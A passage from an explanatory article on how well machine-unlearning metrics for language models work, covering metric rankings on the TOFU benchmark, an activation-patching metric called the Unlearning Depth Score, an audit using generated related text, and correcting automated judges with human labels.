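| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| ROUGE, reworded questions | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
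| Min-K% | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Extraction strength ranked first among the 12 metrics in both studies, so it is the safest of them for facts like those in TOFU. The order of the other 11 changed a lot. Lee and colleagues also used a smaller set of 150 unlearned models, so the formulas may not explain all of the change.

These results may not apply to other kinds of model. In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test of 13 metrics on a model that handles images and text. BLEU, another measure of shared wording, came first with 0.95, and a version of ROUGE came second with 0.92. That version scored 0.96 for robustness to retraining, compared with 0.48 for ROUGE in Dorna and colleagues' study. A developer who relied on the earlier ranking would have avoided one of the best metrics for this model.

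Metrics also affect which unlearning method appears to work best, because researchers use them to choose each method's settings. Dorna and colleagues chose settings using only forgetting and usefulness, since their privacy tests require a reference model that developers rarely have. With those settings, NPO scored 0.06 for privacy and 0.15 overall, compared with 0.53 overall for SimNPO. Lee and colleagues included privacy when choosing settings on the same benchmark, and NPO scored 0.75 overall, compared with 0.73 for SimNPO. The two groups calculate overall scores differently, but the choice of settings probably explains much of NPO's improvement.

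### Moving activations between models

Lee and colleagues also introduced a metric of their own, the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), which tests whether a forgotten fact is still present in a model's activations. It uses activation patching, which means replacing one model's activations with another's partway through a calculation. The calculation involves the original model, the unlearned model and a retrained reference model:

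1. Run the original model on a question and its correct answer, and record the answer's log-probability.
2. At one layer, replace the original model's activations with the reference model's at the positions where it predicts the answer. Record how far the log-probability falls, and call this Δ₁.
3. Do the same with the unlearned model's activations, and call the fall Δ₂.
4. Repeat for every layer, keep those where Δ₁ is above 0.05, and calculate

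UDS = Σ Δ₁ × clip(Δ₂/Δ₁, 0, 1) / Σ Δ₁

where clip limits the ratio to between 0 and 1. If the unlearned model's activations still contain the fact, the original model's later layers can finish the answer, so Δ₂ is close to 0. If the fact is gone, the unlearned model's activations are no more useful than the reference model's, and Δ₂ is close to Δ₁. For one question with the answer "historical fiction", Δ₁ at layer 13 was 1.30 and Δ₂ was 0.30, so only 23% of the fact had gone at that layer.

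The score for that question was 0.21. A simpler method, the logit lens, tries to decode the answer by applying the model's final output step to its middle layers. It gave 0.80, which would suggest that the fact was mostly gone. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning can change the form of the activations so that the output step can't decode them, even though the original model's remaining layers still can.

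Researchers checked the scale of the UDS score with models that had never seen 10%, 50% or all of the forget set. At the smallest model size, these scored 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00, respectively. On the two pools with known histories, UDS had a faithfulness of 0.97, the highest of 20 metrics. It also ranked first for robustness under the new formulas. UDS has an advantage over most of the other metrics because it compares each model with the retrained reference.

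Developers without a reference model can skip the second step and average Δ₂. This ranks models almost identically to the full method, with a rank correlation of 0.994, but no longer shows how close a model is to having forgotten. Clipping also prevents UDS from detecting unlearning that overshoots, because a model that has gone far past the reference scores 1, the same as one that matches it.

UDS can also show which facts a method leaves in place. One model that had learned to reply "I don't know" scored 0.62 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on every other type, including questions about names and book titles. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" contradicts a yes-or-no answer but has no connection with a name. They have tested UDS only on TOFU and on short factual answers.

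### An audit with related text

These tests of unlearning metrics cover the facts in the forget set. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Erasure Illusion* whether seven common metrics give the same result on related text outside that set. In a preliminary experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 12 fantasy novels and fan fiction based on them, then used NPO to unlearn one novel. By the Min-K% metric, sentences from that novel's fan fiction looked less forgotten the further their representations were from those of the novel's sentences.

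The model's familiarity with the fan fiction isn't clear evidence that it remembers the novel, because it had trained on both. A reference model retrained without the novel would have seen the fan fiction too.

The main audit avoids this by generating new sentences. Jia and colleagues fine-tune the original model on the forget set and look for sentences that this makes more probable, which suggests the model can learn them from that data. They repeatedly rephrase these sentences to move their representations away from those of the forget set, and discard any that no longer read naturally. They call the result a surrogate dataset, a term unrelated to surrogate objectives.

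They applied seven metrics to 18 unlearned models, giving 126 comparisons between the forget set and the related sentences. In 77 of these (61.1%), the average scores differed by more than half a standard deviation. The related sentences looked less forgotten in 68 of the 77 and more forgotten in the other nine. The problem was most common for the novel (38 of 42 comparisons), followed by text about biological weapons (22 of 42) and toxic comments (17 of 42). Because the method searches for difficult cases, these figures don't show how often a metric would mislead on ordinary related text.

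One could object that the metrics are right and the unlearning methods are at fault, because the methods suppress little more than the exact text. Jia and colleagues reply that a metric for copyright or safety should still report the worst result across the forget set and related text. That standard is reasonable if the goal is to remove a body of knowledge. But if the goal is to remove the influence of particular records, the related text may also score as familiar under the reference model, in which case it should get a different score from the forget set.

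### Where the checking can stop

Researchers also need to check every metric they use to judge another metric. Razin and colleagues' experiments used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the true reward. Measuring spurious correctness depends on Gemini-3-Pro, and Jia and colleagues' audit uses a fine-tuned model's probabilities to decide what counts as related. A test that retrains a model or optimizes a prompt can also give the model the knowledge the test is meant to detect.

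Human labels limit this regress when people can recognize the goal. They also let researchers correct a judge's results without labelling everything. If the judge flags a share t of real successes and a share f of failures, and it reports a success rate of m, the true rate is

p = (m − f) / (t − f)

If a labelled sample shows that t is 95% and f is 33%, a reported rate of 40% corresponds to a true rate of about 11%. The sample has to come from the same model and attack as the reported rate, because f can change with both. If researchers used an f of 5% from an older model that mostly refuses, they would estimate the true rate at about 39%.

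Labels have errors too. If the 800 labels in Zhu and colleagues' study were spread evenly, each model had about 200. With a true rate of 10%, the estimate would be uncertain by about 4 percentage points either way, and somewhat more because the responses came from only 50 requests. The labels are also a stand-in for real harm. Zhu and colleagues note that none of the responses contained materially harmful information that people couldn't find elsewhere online.

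When researchers know what a model was trained on, they don't need a judge to decide what it knows. If the training data never mentioned an invented author, the model doesn't know the author's birthplace. Dorna and colleagues' two pools therefore provide firmer ground truth than another model's judgment. But they cover only one small model and 400 questions about invented people, and Chen and colleagues' results show how much the ranking of metrics can change in other settings. Developers seldom have a matching model that lacks the knowledge a large model learned in pretraining, so they have to choose a metric using the artificial case and then check it on their own model with human labels or recovery tests.
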